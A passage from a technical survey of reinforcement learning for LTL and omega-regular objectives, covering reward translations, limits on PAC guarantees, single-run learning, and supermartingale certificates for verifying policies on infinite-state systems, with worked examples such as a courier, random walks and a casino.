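3. At every accepting transition, send the run to t with probability 1 − ζ, and multiply the probabilities of the original successors by ζ.
4. Pay a reward of 1 for every step in t and nothing elsewhere.

The average reward of a policy is then its probability of reaching t, which serves as its score. A run that would take infinitely many accepting transitions jumps to t with probability one. A run that would take only k of them avoids t with probability ζ^k. If f(k) is the probability that a run of the policy takes exactly k accepting transitions and so fails, the policy's score is

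1 − Σₖ f(k) · ζ^k

For any ζ between zero and one, a policy that succeeds almost surely has a score of one, because every f(k) is zero. For any other policy, some f(k) is positive, and since ζ^k is also positive, the score is below one.

When the best success probability is below one, ζ must be close enough to one. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.6 and takes no accepting transitions when it fails, while policy B succeeds with probability 0.5 and takes three accepting transitions before failing.

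| ζ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.938 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.636 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.600 | 0.571 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.600 | 0.515 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.501 | 1 |

B has the higher score until ζ reaches about 0.928, although A is the better policy throughout. The score exceeds the true success probability by Σₖ f(k) · (1 − ζ^k). Since 1 − ζ^k is at most k(1 − ζ), this excess is at most (1 − ζ) · Σₖ k · f(k). For B, the sum is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the excess at ζ = 0.99 is at most 0.015. Once the largest excess is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best success probabilities, the policy with the highest score also has the highest success probability. Hahn and colleagues use a bound of this kind to prove that every MDP has some ζ above which maximising the score also maximises the probability of success.

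Both the gap and the expected number of accepting transitions depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so the algorithm can't compute a sufficient ζ in advance. Shao (2025) argues in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that it is unclear in practice how to choose the key parameters of existing methods with optimality guarantees.

The score is also an upper bound on the success probability, so a policy can score above a required threshold without meeting it. At ζ = 0.9, B scores 0.636 and seems to meet a threshold of 0.6, but it succeeds with probability only 0.5.

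Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 models with up to 122 states. They trained policies with standard algorithms, and a model checker confirmed the learned success probabilities. The best probability was 0.823 on a small Frozen Lake grid, 0.5 on another model, and 1 on the remaining 19.

One of the models shows that the choice of ζ matters in practice even for almost-sure satisfaction. It has two chains of states, one with accepting transitions along its whole length that ends in a component without any, and one with no accepting transitions until it reaches an accepting component. With 20 accepting transitions on the losing chain and ζ = 0.5, the losing policy would score about 0.999999, which is too close to one to distinguish reliably with learned estimates. Q-learning ran for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. For low ζ, its estimates for the two chains were equal, so the learned policy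 chose between them at random and succeeded with probability 0.5. It selected the winning chain only for larger ζ, and its estimate for the losing chain reached the true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999.

### No guarantee after finitely many samples

Other reinforcement learning problems, such as those with discounted rewards, allow a standard guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Given an error ε and a failure probability δ, the algorithm returns a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is within ε of the best. The number of samples it draws is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

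*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL objective allows a PAC guarantee for all MDPs if and only if, for some fixed k, the first k steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "The light is on for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach h" doesn't. Rabin and Streett objectives are prefix-independent, meaning that changing the first few steps of a run never changes whether the run satisfies the objective. They can therefore meet the condition only if every run satisfies them or every run fails them, so the result rules out such a guarantee for all other Rabin and Streett objectives.

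The proof uses two MDPs that look the same until a rare event occurs. Both start in state g, and the objective is to reach h. In one MDP, action 1 leads to h with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end q with probability p. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Otherwise, the run stays in g. In either MDP, repeating the right action reaches h with probability one, and repeating the wrong one reaches q with probability one.

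As long as an algorithm has seen no transition out of g, it has no evidence about which MDP it is in. No policy is nearly optimal in both, so in at least one of them the algorithm returns a bad policy with probability at least 1/2. The probability of seeing no transition out of g in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. A failure probability of at most δ therefore requires (1 − p)^N / 2 ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

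For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every MDP. For other LTL objectives, Yang and colleagues replace the states with suitably labelled chains and loops, so that satisfying the objective again amounts to choosing the right action.

The same problem arises for almost-sure satisfaction. It depends only on which transitions have non-zero probability, but a finite sample can't establish this, just as no number of safe laps rules out a small probability of leaving the courier's loop. The algorithm needs outside information, such as a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues point to a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that has a PAC guarantee if the user supplies such a bound.

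Yang et al. also measured this dependence for the methods of Sadigh et al. and Hahn et al., and for another translation, which Bozkurt et al. had published in 2020. On the pair of MDPs above, they used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training until their estimate of the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best had a standard deviation of at most 0.01. The number of samples needed to raise this probability to 0.9 grew steeply as p fell. They reached the same conclusion with a second model, adapted from a case study by Sadigh et al.

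### The petrol station

An algorithm that runs forever can still meet a weaker guarantee, that its policies eventually become optimal. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, gave the first such guarantee for all omega-regular objectives without prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. They translate the objective into an average reward because no translation from LTL into discounted rewards preserves optimality in every MDP.

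The first proof shows by contradiction that rewards for single transitions are not enough. In its example, a car on a road can either stay there or drive to a petrol station, from which it returns to the road. Every action is deterministic, and the objective is to visit the station exactly once.

No choice of transition rewards makes every policy with the highest average reward satisfy the objective. A policy that satisfies it visits the station once and then stays on the road forever. The trip has frequency zero, so the policy's average reward equals the reward for staying on the road. A policy that never leaves the road has the same average reward but fails the objective. Therefore, if a policy that satisfies the objective has the highest average reward, so does one that fails it.

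The rewards fail here even if the designer knows every transition probability. Adding the automaton's position to the state lets rewards distinguish the two policies, because the reward for staying on the road can then depend on how many visits the car has made. But rewards for single transitions can fail even for a Rabin objective on the product. Suppose an MDP has states g and b, and a run must eventually stay in g forever. The policy that never leaves g has the same average reward as the one that moves to b only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, whatever the rewards are. So if the first policy is optimal, the second is too, even though it always violates the objective.

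### A reward machine that remembers

Le and colleagues use a reward machine, a finite automaton that observes the run and whose current position helps to determine each reward. If the support is known, their construction works on the product with a deterministic Rabin automaton:

1. Find good end components with exactly one action per state. Every good end component contains one, because a deterministic memoryless policy is enough for a Rabin objective.
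2. List enough of these small components to cover every state that belongs to any of them.
3. Assign to each covered state its action in the first component on the list that contains it.
4. Pay 1 for every step that starts in a covered state, and nothing for other steps.
5. If the run ever takes a different action in a covered state, pay nothing from then on.

Rewarding every step in an ordinary good end component would not work. If the objective is to visit b infinitely often, g and b together form a good end component, but a policy could collect the full reward by staying in g forever. The assigned actions prevent this. The permanent loss of reward also rules out policies that deviate ever more rarely, such as the powers-of-two policy.

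Under this machine, a run's average reward is one if the run enters a covered state and takes the assigned actions forever, and zero otherwise. As with the overlapping Rabin components earlier, the fixed order makes a run with average reward one settle in one component, where it almost surely satisfies the objective. A policy's average reward is therefore at most its probability of success.

Conversely, almost every successful run reaches a covered state. Changing any policy to switch to the assigned actions when it first enters such a state therefore gives an average reward at least as high as the policy's original success probability. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest success probability, and every policy that maximises average reward also maximises success probability.

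For a threshold requirement, this translation is safe because it can understate a policy's probability of success but not overstate it. A policy whose true average reward is 0.95 succeeds with probability at least 0.95, but a score of 0.95 under the ζ construction does not guarantee this.

If the support is unknown, the machine also records every transition it has seen, and assigns actions as if no others existed. For example, it rewards a leaking patrol loop as if it were safe until the courier first falls into the river. A new transition can change the components, so discovering one can restore rewards to a run that had lost them. These early errors don't distort the average over an infinite run, because a run that repeats the same actions forever almost surely reveals all their possible outcomes. But the machine needs a position for every set of transitions, so it can be exponentially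 large, whereas with known support it needs only one more position than the Rabin automaton.

Le and colleagues then show how to learn a policy with the highest average reward. In round k, their algorithm uses an existing PAC method to solve a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, error 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail. Once the discount factor is high enough and the error small enough, every successful round returns a policy with the highest average reward. So with probability one, every policy from some round onwards is optimal. The user can't tell when that round has arrived, which is consistent with the impossibility of PAC guarantees.

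### Ranking policies that are not optimal

A translation that identifies the best policies may still rank the others badly. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by which rankings of memoryless policies each can produce. They prove that LTL, average rewards and reward machines with discounting can each express a task that the other two cannot.

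The MDP with states g and b shows why average rewards on single transitions can't always rank policies as an LTL objective does. Suppose the objective is to visit b infinitely often, and consider memoryless policies that leave g with probability x at each step and return from b on the next step. The policy succeeds with probability one for every positive x and fails for x = 0, so the average reward should be the same for all positive x and lower for x = 0. But as x approaches zero, the average reward approaches that of staying in g forever, so if it is the same for every positive x, it must also have that value at x = 0.

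Le and colleagues' result is compatible with this because their reward machines have memory and use average rewards, and their translation only has to rank the right policies highest. Subramani and colleagues focus on the whole ranking because training often stops before finding an optimal policy, and a reward that ranks the intermediate policies correctly is more likely to guide training well.

### Learning in a single run

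Most of these methods restart the system regularly during training. For example, a courier who falls into the river starts the next episode back at the depot. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from one uninterrupted run.

They assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. They also assume that adding a finite beginning to a successful run never makes it fail, which holds for every Rabin and Streett objective. The highest success probability is then either zero or one, because if the MDP has a good end component, the controller can reach it from every state with probability one. A threshold of 0.95 can therefore be met exactly when almost-sure satisfaction is possible. The courier's map isn't communicating, because the courier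 can't return to the depot from the river or the posts.

Even if the MDP is communicating, its product with an automaton may not be. A wrong guess can leave the automaton stuck in a position from which it never accepts, and a learner with only a single run would then learn nothing more. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton to its initial position without changing the state of the MDP. Each accepting transition gives a reward of 1, and each reset gives a negative reward c.

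The penalty c has to be large enough to deter policies that fail repeatedly. Suppose a successful policy takes an accepting transition only once in 100 steps. Another policy repeats an eleven-step cycle in which it guesses wrongly, takes nine accepting transitions before the guess fails, and then resets. With c = −1, the failing policy earns (9 − 1)/11, or about 0.73 per step, while the successful one earns 0.01. With c = −10, the failing policy's average is negative. In general, c = −1/f is low enough if every memoryless policy that keeps resetting does so with frequency at least f. Since f depends on the unknown probabilities, the user again has to guess a parameter.

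With a sufficient penalty, a memoryless policy on the product that maximises the average reward resets only finitely often. Because the MDP is assumed to be communicating, all the policy's recurrent classes have the same average reward; otherwise the policy could do better by moving from a class with a lower average to one with a higher average. If this average is positive, every class contains an accepting transition and the policy succeeds with probability one. This closes the gap in the argument about recurrent classes, where the overall average could be high even if one class had zero reward. Differential Q-learning, an algorithm for average rewards, is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy for a suitable c.

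Kazemi and colleagues compared the method with those of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues. For training without restarts, they tried 200 random parameter combinations for each method and model, with 10 million steps each. On many models, the older methods never produced a successful policy. The new method reached success probability one with some combinations on every model.

In a second comparison on ten models, the older methods could restart and all parameters were tuned by hand. The new method was then the fastest on only three models. It took 0.99 seconds on a small Frozen Lake grid, where the older methods took about 20 and 10 seconds. On a grid with 1,296 states, it took 16.4 seconds, and the older methods took about three seconds each. One model needed a reset penalty of 150.

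The paper also covers maximising a separate average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the objective. As with the network service that must keep shutting down for maintenance, reaching the maximum can require infinite memory, but finite memory comes close. In Kazemi and colleagues' example, the policy must visit state a infinitely often, but only steps elsewhere earn a reward of 1. Collecting k rewards between visits to a gives an average of k/(k + 2), so k = 198 is enough for 0.99. On seven test models, the learned policies satisfied the objective with probability one and came close to the best average reward.

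### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, return to the observation that a PAC guarantee is possible if the algorithm is given a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. Their algorithm starts with a guess for this bound and keeps lowering the guess. It learns to reach a target with the highest probability, without using rewards. For a Rabin or Streett objective, the target would be the set of states from which almost-sure satisfaction is possible.

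In stage k, the algorithm sets the guessed bound, the allowed error and the allowed failure probability all to 2⁻ᵏ. It simulates the MDP, estimates the transition probabilities and computes a policy from lower and upper bounds on the value of each state. The guessed bound determines how many times the algorithm repeats the actions of an apparent end component before treating the component as real. If an action had an exit with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, then n repetitions would miss it with probability at most (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ.

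Once the guess is low enough, every stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, a positive gap separates the best success probability from the next best. Once the allowed error is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy must be exactly optimal. For the courier with both routes open, the smallest transition probability and the gap between the road and the bridge are both 0.02. Since 2⁻⁶ is about 0.016, both conditions hold from stage 6 onwards. The probability of failure in stage 6 or later is at most 2⁻⁶ + 2⁻⁷ + …, or about 0.03.

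The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages return a suboptimal policy. Le and colleagues' theorem also states that all policies from some round onwards are optimal, although Palasamudram and colleagues read it as convergence of the success probability alone and so describe their own result as stronger. The advance is that the decisive stage now depends on recognisable features of the MDP, its smallest transition probability and the gap between policies.

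A general lower bound on the gap is too small to be of much practical use. It is (2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the maximum, over all actions, of the least common denominator of the action's transition probabilities. For the courier's four states and two actions, with D = 50, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻³⁵, which would put the decisive stage at 115 instead of 6.

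Palasamudram and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine standard verification models with 7 to 27,766 states. They ran ten trials on each, with a limit of 36 hours on a single processor core. The proof requires an extremely large number of simulations, so the tests used a much smaller number that grows with the square of k. The proof therefore does not cover the practical variant they tested.

The success probability of the learned policy settled at stage 2 on the median model and at stage 7 on the slowest. It reached the best possible value on seven models, and on the other two it reached 0.49 instead of 0.50 and 0.54 instead of 0.55. One of the seven was trivial, because no policy could reach the target with positive probability. The number of samples ranged from 55 to about 569 million. On a model of the dining philosophers, a standard problem about processes that share resources, the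 policy was optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds on the success probability, which are needed to confirm this, began to converge only around stage 16.

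## Proof certificates for systems with infinitely many states, 2016 to 2026

Most guarantees for learned policies assume that the MDP has finitely many states. A system can have infinitely many if its state includes a real number, such as the temperature of a heated room, or the length of a queue with no upper limit. Algorithms based on end components cannot handle such systems, because they have to list all the states.

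The theory behind these algorithms also fails. If the room's temperature changes by a random amount with a continuous distribution, it typically never takes exactly the same value twice, so a run visits no state infinitely often. A random walk that drifts upward can permanently leave every finite set of states.

One way to handle infinitely many states is to divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as a state, but six variables with 100 intervals each give 10¹² cells. The alternative is a supermartingale certificate, a function on states whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next. Checking a certificate requires examining only single steps.

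A stricter certificate for reaching a target is a non-negative function V whose expected value falls by at least a fixed ε > 0 at every step until the run reaches the target. If V starts at v, the run takes at most v/ε steps on average to get there, because otherwise the expected value of V would become negative.

### Recurrence and persistence

Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan extended this idea to infinite runs in *Deductive Proofs of Almost Sure Persistence and Recurrence Properties* (2016). Recurrence means visiting a set T infinitely often, and persistence means eventually staying in a set forever. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues restate the conditions for recurrence in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025). V must be non-negative, its expected value must fall by at least ε at every step from outside T, and it may rise by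 at most a constant M at a step from inside T.

Suppose a queue grows by one request with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise shrinks by one, or stays empty if it is already empty. Let T be the empty queue and V the queue's length. Outside T, V falls by ε = 0.2 per step on average, and one step after T its expected value is M = 0.4. A queue of 50 requests therefore empties within 250 steps on average. Whenever the queue starts to fill again, V is finite, so the queue almost surely empties again. It is therefore almost surely empty infinitely often.

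Persistence holds almost surely if V falls in expectation by at least ε at every step from outside the desired set and never rises in expectation at steps from inside it. The expected number of steps outside the set is then at most v/ε, so that number is almost surely finite.

### One certificate for each Streett pair

A run satisfies a Streett pair (R, G) if it visits R only finitely often (persistence) or G infinitely often (recurrence). A system can satisfy the pair almost surely even if neither property holds almost surely. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, give the example of a process that starts at 0 and, with probability 0.5 each, counts up through 1, 2, 3 and so on or down through −1, −3, −5 and so on. R contains the non-negative numbers and G the even ones. Runs that count up visit G infinitely often, and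 runs that count down never return to R. The 2016 rules cannot prove that this process satisfies the pair almost surely, because each rule proves a single property with probability one.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy introduce the Streett supermartingale, a non-negative function V with constants ε and M above zero such that the expected value of V

- falls by at least ε at every step from a state in R but not in G
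- rises by at most M at every step from a state in G
- does not rise at any other step.

In the example, V can be 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. From a positive odd number, V falls from 1 to 0. From an even number it rises by 1, which the second condition allows. Along the negative odd numbers it stays at 1.

The proof uses a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund. Let Vₜ, Uₜ and Wₜ be non-negative quantities that depend only on the run up to time t, and suppose that at every step

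E[Vₜ₊₁ | the run up to time t] ≤ Vₜ − Uₜ + Wₜ

Then, with probability one, either the sum of all Uₜ is finite or the sum of all Wₜ is infinite.

To see why, fix a number c and stop the run just before the sum of the Wₜ would exceed c. Until then, the Wₜ have added at most c to V, so the expected sum of the Uₜ is at most V₀ + c. Therefore, almost every run whose Wₜ sum to at most c has a finite sum of Uₜ. Taking c = 1, 2, 3 and so on covers every run on which the sum of the Wₜ is finite.

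For a Streett pair, Uₜ equals ε in the states of R outside G and zero elsewhere, while Wₜ equals M in G and zero elsewhere. If a run visits G only finitely often, the sum of the Wₜ is finite, so almost surely the sum of the Uₜ is also finite and the run visits R only finitely often. The theorem allows different runs to satisfy different halves of the pair, so neither half has to hold almost surely.

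An objective with several pairs needs one certificate for each pair. The conditions only have to hold in a supporting invariant, a set of states that contains the initial state and that the system never leaves. For an arbitrary omega-regular property, the certificates apply to the product of the system with a deterministic Streett automaton, as in the finite case.

### Finding a policy and its certificate together

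To find a certificate, Abate and colleagues fix a template such as V(x) = αx + β for each automaton position and use a solver to find suitable coefficients. If the policy and the invariant also have templates, the solver can find them together with the certificate.

In one example, each step multiplies a variable x by a number κ and adds a random disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. Starting from 100, x must settle between −1 and 1 without first falling below −1. The policy κ = 0.5 works, with the certificate V(x) = x + 1 until x has dropped below 1 and V = 0 afterwards. While x is at least 1, V falls by at least 0.5 per step in expectation. This proves that x takes at most 202 steps on average to drop below 1, although it always takes exactly seven.

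The conditions must hold for infinitely many values of x. If everything is linear, Farkas' lemma reduces them to finitely many constraints, because a linear inequality that follows from others also follows by adding non-negative multiples of them. For example, "0.5x + 1 ≤ x + 0.5 whenever x ≥ 1" follows from multiplying x ≥ 1 by 0.5 and rearranging. The solver must then find the multipliers along with the other unknowns. If the policy and the invariant are already known, the problem becomes a linear program.

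The prototype solved eleven problems in 0.09 to 28.93 seconds each. In one of them, a heater must eventually keep a room between 292 and 298 kelvins when it is 280 kelvins outside. The prototype found a policy that adds 9.35 − x/32 kelvins per step at temperature x. This brings the room close to 294.5 kelvins, and from some point on it stays within 2.5 kelvins of that temperature despite random fluctuations.

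Another room's temperature must always stay below 310 kelvins, and if the room is cold infinitely often, it must also be hot infinitely often. The computation took 28.58 seconds, or 4.64 seconds when the designers supplied an invariant and a fixed rule that cools the room at 305 kelvins and above.

The prototype also found a policy with one bit of memory for the objective "if x is at most 0 infinitely often, it is at least 100 infinitely often". With the bit set, the policy raises x by about 56 per step until x exceeds 112, then lets it drift down to 102 and sets the bit again.

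### Splitting a threshold proof in two

A Streett supermartingale can prove only that an objective holds with probability one. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) extends it to probability thresholds. For a fixed memoryless policy and a prefix-independent objective, let h(s) be the probability of satisfying the objective from state s. The paper proves that h(s) equals the probability that h stays above some positive number along the whole run from s, where the number may differ from run to run.

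The proof uses Lévy's zero-one law. On failing runs, h almost surely tends to zero, so it has no positive lower bound. On successful runs, h almost surely tends to one, so it is below 1/2 at only finitely many steps. Almost surely, h is not zero at any of these steps, because a run that reaches a state with h = 0 succeeds from there with probability zero. Hence h almost surely has a positive lower bound on successful runs.

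Now let Iₖ be the set of states where h is at least 1/k. On a run that stays in Iₖ forever, h cannot tend to zero, so almost every such run succeeds. As k grows, the probability of staying in Iₖ forever rises towards the success probability. To prove that a policy succeeds with probability at least p, it is therefore enough to find a region I such that

1. the run stays in I forever with probability at least p
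2. almost every run that stays in I forever satisfies the objective.

The first part needs a stochastic invariant, which is a region I together with one of Laurenti and Lahijanian's barrier functions, V₀, for the case β = 0. V₀ is non-negative, is at least 1 outside I, and does not rise in expected value at any step from inside I. The probability of ever leaving I is then at most the initial value of V₀, because if each run is stopped when it first leaves I, the expected value of V₀ never exceeds its initial value, and every run that has left has a V₀ of at least 1.

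For the second part, the Streett supermartingale for each pair has to meet its conditions only inside I, so an objective with k pairs needs k + 1 functions.

### The walk from state 10

Consider again the walk that moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, and that stops at 0. From state 10, it reaches 0 with probability (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.670. For any y above 10, Abate and colleagues use the region I = {0, …, y − 1} and the functions

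V₀(x) = (1 − (49/51)^x) / (1 − (49/51)^y)
V₁(x) = y − x

V₀(x) is the exact probability that the walk reaches y before 0. It equals 1 at y, and its expected value stays constant inside I.

V₁ measures the distance to the exit, although the objective is to reach 0. The walk drifts upward, so V₁ falls by 0.02 per step in expectation until the walk stops. The walk therefore cannot stay between 0 and y forever, so a run that never reaches y almost surely reaches 0.

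| y | Probability of leaving I | Certified probability of reaching 0 | Bound on the average number of steps before reaching 0 or y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 4,500 |
| 200 | 0.3298 | 0.6702 | 9,500 |

With y = 50, the certificate counts every run that reaches 50 as a failure, but some of these runs later return to 0. The runs that return have a total probability of about 0.38 × (49/51)⁵⁰, or 0.05, which is the gap between 0.62 and 0.67.

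No choice of the region I eliminates the gap completely. If I contains every state, the runs that climb forever stay in I and fail, so the second part of the proof is false. If I omits a state above 10, the proof does not count the runs that visit that state and later return to 0.

A lower bound on the probability of the complementary objective gives an upper bound on the success probability. Abate and colleagues consider a walk that has the same probabilities but starts at 50, with the objective of eventually staying at or above 100 without ever falling below 10. Using a region that ends at 100, they prove that the probability of meeting this objective is between 0.80 and 0.83. Using a region that ends at 200 narrows the range to between 0.80 and 0.81.

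### Which true claims have a certificate

In a finite Markov chain, the split proves the exact value. The region I contains all states from which success has positive probability. For the courier with the road closed, these are the depot and the posts, and the probability of staying there is exactly 0.98. The Streett supermartingales also exist, because V(s) can be the expected number of visits to R outside G before the run next reaches G or leaves I. This expected number is always finite in such a chain.

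In a general system, a suitable region exists for every threshold below the true probability. The whole proof then exists only if the second part has a certificate, and Streett supermartingales do not cover every case. When G is empty, a Streett supermartingale can exist only if the average number of visits to R is finite, but a run can almost surely stop visiting R even when that average is infinite.

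Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate the limits of Streett supermartingales with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent, but once in debt the gambler wins with a smaller probability, say 0.45. A solvent gambler falls into debt with probability one, but the average number of tosses before this happens is infinite. A gambler one dollar in debt becomes solvent again with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The gambler therefore almost surely ends up in debt forever, after falling into debt 5.5 times on average. No Streett supermartingale can prove this, because the average number of tosses while solvent is infinite.

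For each pair, Abate and Ichtchenko add a set J of states that are in I but outside R. The probability of returning to R from any state in J is at most a fixed number below one. From every state in I, the run must almost surely reach G or J, or leave I. A run that stays in I and visits G only finitely often then either stops visiting R or visits J infinitely often. In the second case, each visit to J gives the run at least a fixed positive chance of never returning to R, so it almost surely stops visiting R. In the casino example, J is the set of all debts.

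A suitable J always exists when almost every run that stays in I satisfies the objective. For example, J can contain all the states of I outside R from which the probability of returning to R is at most 0.5. It then remains to prove that runs almost surely reach certain sets, and complete certificates for this were already known for countable state spaces. This gives the first complete certificates for almost-sure omega-regular properties on countable state spaces. For threshold properties, the bounds proved by the certificates can come arbitrarily close to the true probability. For continuous state spaces, I and J still exist, but the completeness proof does not provide functions to certify them.

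*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) defines several certificates that are strictly more powerful than Streett supermartingales. Some of them assign a probability distribution to each state instead of a number. According to Abate and Ichtchenko, it is hard to automate the search for certificates that may use arbitrary distributions.

### Thresholds through Büchi automata

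Henzinger and colleagues certify thresholds on the product of the system and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, the kind that Hahn and colleagues used for learning. A run is accepted if it visits one set of states infinitely often, so two functions are enough for any property. The controller must also resolve the automaton's nondeterministic choices, and both functions must work with the same choice. Otherwise, one choice might keep the run safe while only another made progress.

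The first function, V_safe, bounds the probability of leaving the safe region, which is the set of states where V_safe is negative. It starts at or below some η < 0 and is at least zero wherever the automaton can no longer accept. Until it exceeds zero, its expected value falls by at least ε per step, and its change in each step lies in an interval of length M. The probability of staying in the safe region is then at least 1 − exp(8ηε/M²). The second function is a recurrence certificate whose conditions need to hold only inside that region.

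The running example is a walk on the real line that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a random number between −2 and 1, but the walk freezes if it ever exceeds 100. It must be at or below 0 infinitely often. With V_safe = 5x/16 − 9, η is −8, ε is 5/32 and M is 1, so the probability of failure is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005.

The exponential bound makes simple functions more useful. A single linear V₀ could not serve as a stochastic invariant here, because a linear function that is non-negative on the whole line is constant. If V_safe is linear, however, the bound on the change per step excludes unbounded disturbances, such as Gaussian noise. Henzinger and colleagues note that their certificates are incomplete, so a policy may meet its threshold without having a certificate.

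### What the searches found

Abate and colleagues tested their 2025 method on random walks with templates of increasing degree. For the upward-drifting walk from state 10, whose true value is 0.670, the results were:

| Degree of the polynomial | Certified lower bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.380 | 8.64 |
| 3 | 0.545 | 9.87 |
| 4 | 0.601 | 24.02 |
| 5 | 0.621 | 88.17 |

The upper bound was 0.671 in every case because its template was exponential. The exact V₀ is also exponential, so polynomials can only approximate it. On two fair walks, the exact V₀ is linear, and the lower and upper bounds agreed to three decimal places, at 0.166 for one walk and 0.250 for the other.

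The same method found policies that meet given thresholds. In 0.69 seconds, it found a policy that sets the bias of a random walk so that the walk reaches 0 with probability at least 0.999. In another problem, a counter starts at 1, goes up by one on each success, and drops to 0 on the first failure and stays there. The policy must choose the success probability so that the counter reaches 20 with probability between 0.499 and 0.501. This requires a success probability of about 0.964, and the search took 0.87 seconds.

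Henzinger and colleagues certified a probability of 0.9999 for six properties of their walk and for five properties of a version with a controller. The controlled walk drifts away from its target unless the controller pushes it back. The certificate searches all used linear templates and took between 0.35 and 172.28 seconds.

The two sets of times are not directly comparable because Abate and colleagues looked for tight bounds in the first set of tests, whereas Henzinger and colleagues looked for one high bound on systems where failure was very unlikely. Both teams tested small models, mostly with a single variable, so the results give little indication of how the searches would perform on a robot with a dozen variables.

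### Neural networks and value functions

A neural network can replace the polynomial template, as in the learner-verifier framework that Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić described in a 2023 paper. The learner trains one network as the controller and another as the certificate. A separate verifier checks the certificate's conditions over the whole region and returns the states where they fail, and the learner trains on those states again. The guarantee comes from the verifier, so it doesn't depend on how the networks were trained. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) cites work of this kind on stability, reaching a target while avoiding danger, and policies composed of several parts.

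Reinforcement learning might also supply certificates for general Streett objectives. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for every step in G and for every step in a state from which the run never visits R or G again. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from s, discounted by γ per step. They prove that W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s) is a Streett supermartingale if the policy satisfies the pair almost surely and the average time from R to a rewarded state has an upper bound.

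For the courier who always takes the road, suppose R contains all states and G contains the two posts. With γ = 0.9, V is 10 at the posts and about 8.18 at the depot, so W is 0 at the posts and 1.82 at the depot. After one attempt at the road from the depot, the expected value of W is half as large, 0.91, as the certificate requires.

This reward design requires knowing which sets the policy never leaves, but a second design in the same paper needs only the specification. The theorems also cover continuous state spaces, but Abate and colleagues tested them only on finite grid worlds, where they could compute the value functions by solving equations. A learned value function is approximate, and small errors may break the certificate. For example, if the average time to a rewarded state can be as long as 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, the theorem guarantees a fall of only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per step,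 while the values can be as high as 100.

### Templates and the need for a model

If a search fails, the policy may still be correct. A valid certificate may need a higher degree or a different kind of function, or the solver may have run out of time. Both teams' algorithms also need a formula for the template's expected value after one step, which in practice limits them to systems with polynomial or piecewise polynomial dynamics.

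All these certificates assume a known model. If the walk from state 10 actually moves up with probability 0.52 instead of the model's 0.51, it reaches 0 with probability (48/52)¹⁰, or about 0.45, and the certified bound of 0.62 is false.

Almost-sure claims about infinite systems can fail in the same way, as with the earlier random walks. If a solvent gambler actually wins with probability 0.51 on the casino's supposedly fair coin, the chance of never falling into debt is about 0.08. The fixed margin ε in a Streett supermartingale gives some protection, because small errors in the probabilities may reduce the expected fall without eliminating it. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checking a certificate while the system runs.

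## Shields and test runs for policies in use, 2018 to 2026

A certificate requires a model of the system, but an operator whose policy is already running may have only a log of what has happened so far. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of property by whether such a log can prove a violation. A recorded collision proves a violation of "the drone never collides", but no finite log can prove a violation of "the drone eventually reaches its destination", because the drone may still arrive.

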